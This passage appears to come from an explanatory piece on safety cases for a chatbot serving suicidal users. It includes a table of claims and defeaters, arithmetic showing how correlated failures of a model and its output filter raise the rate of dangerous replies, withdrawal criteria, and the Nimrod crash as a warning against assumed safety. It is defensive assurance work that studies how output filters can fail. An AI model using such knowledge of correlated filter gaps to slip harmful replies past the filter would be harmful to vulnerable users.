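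| Reviewers respond to serious cases within an hour | Unannounced drills, including nights and weekends | Flags increase faster than staff can read them |
| Staff would notice if the app got worse and could reverse the change | Weekly random samples and a rehearsed return to the old version | The sample is too small to detect a dangerous increase |
| No further precaution is worth its burden | A written comparison with stricter filters, a later release and keeping the old model | Someone finds a cheap precaution that the comparison left out |

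To support the first two claims, the developer should test the model and filter together rather than multiply the results of separate tests. Suppose separate tests show that the model fails in at most 0.3% of conversations with suicidal users, and that the filter misses 10% of dangerous replies. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous reply gets through in at most 0.03% of these conversations. If 1.2 million at-risk users each have one such conversation a week, that is at most 360 conversations a week. But if the filter misses half of the dangerous replies in the conversations that confuse the model, the limit rises to 1,800.

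The developer should also state in advance what would make it withdraw the model, such as a doubling in confirmed failures, and name the person who can order a withdrawal at night. After any change to the model, filter or system instructions, it should re-examine the parts of the argument that depend on what changed.

The greatest danger with a safety case is that the people writing it will start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military plane, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the plane was safe anyway and had missed the hazards that caused the fire. A chatbot developer should therefore give its safety case to someone who did not build the model, pay them to find mistakes,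 and keep their objections on file with the answers.
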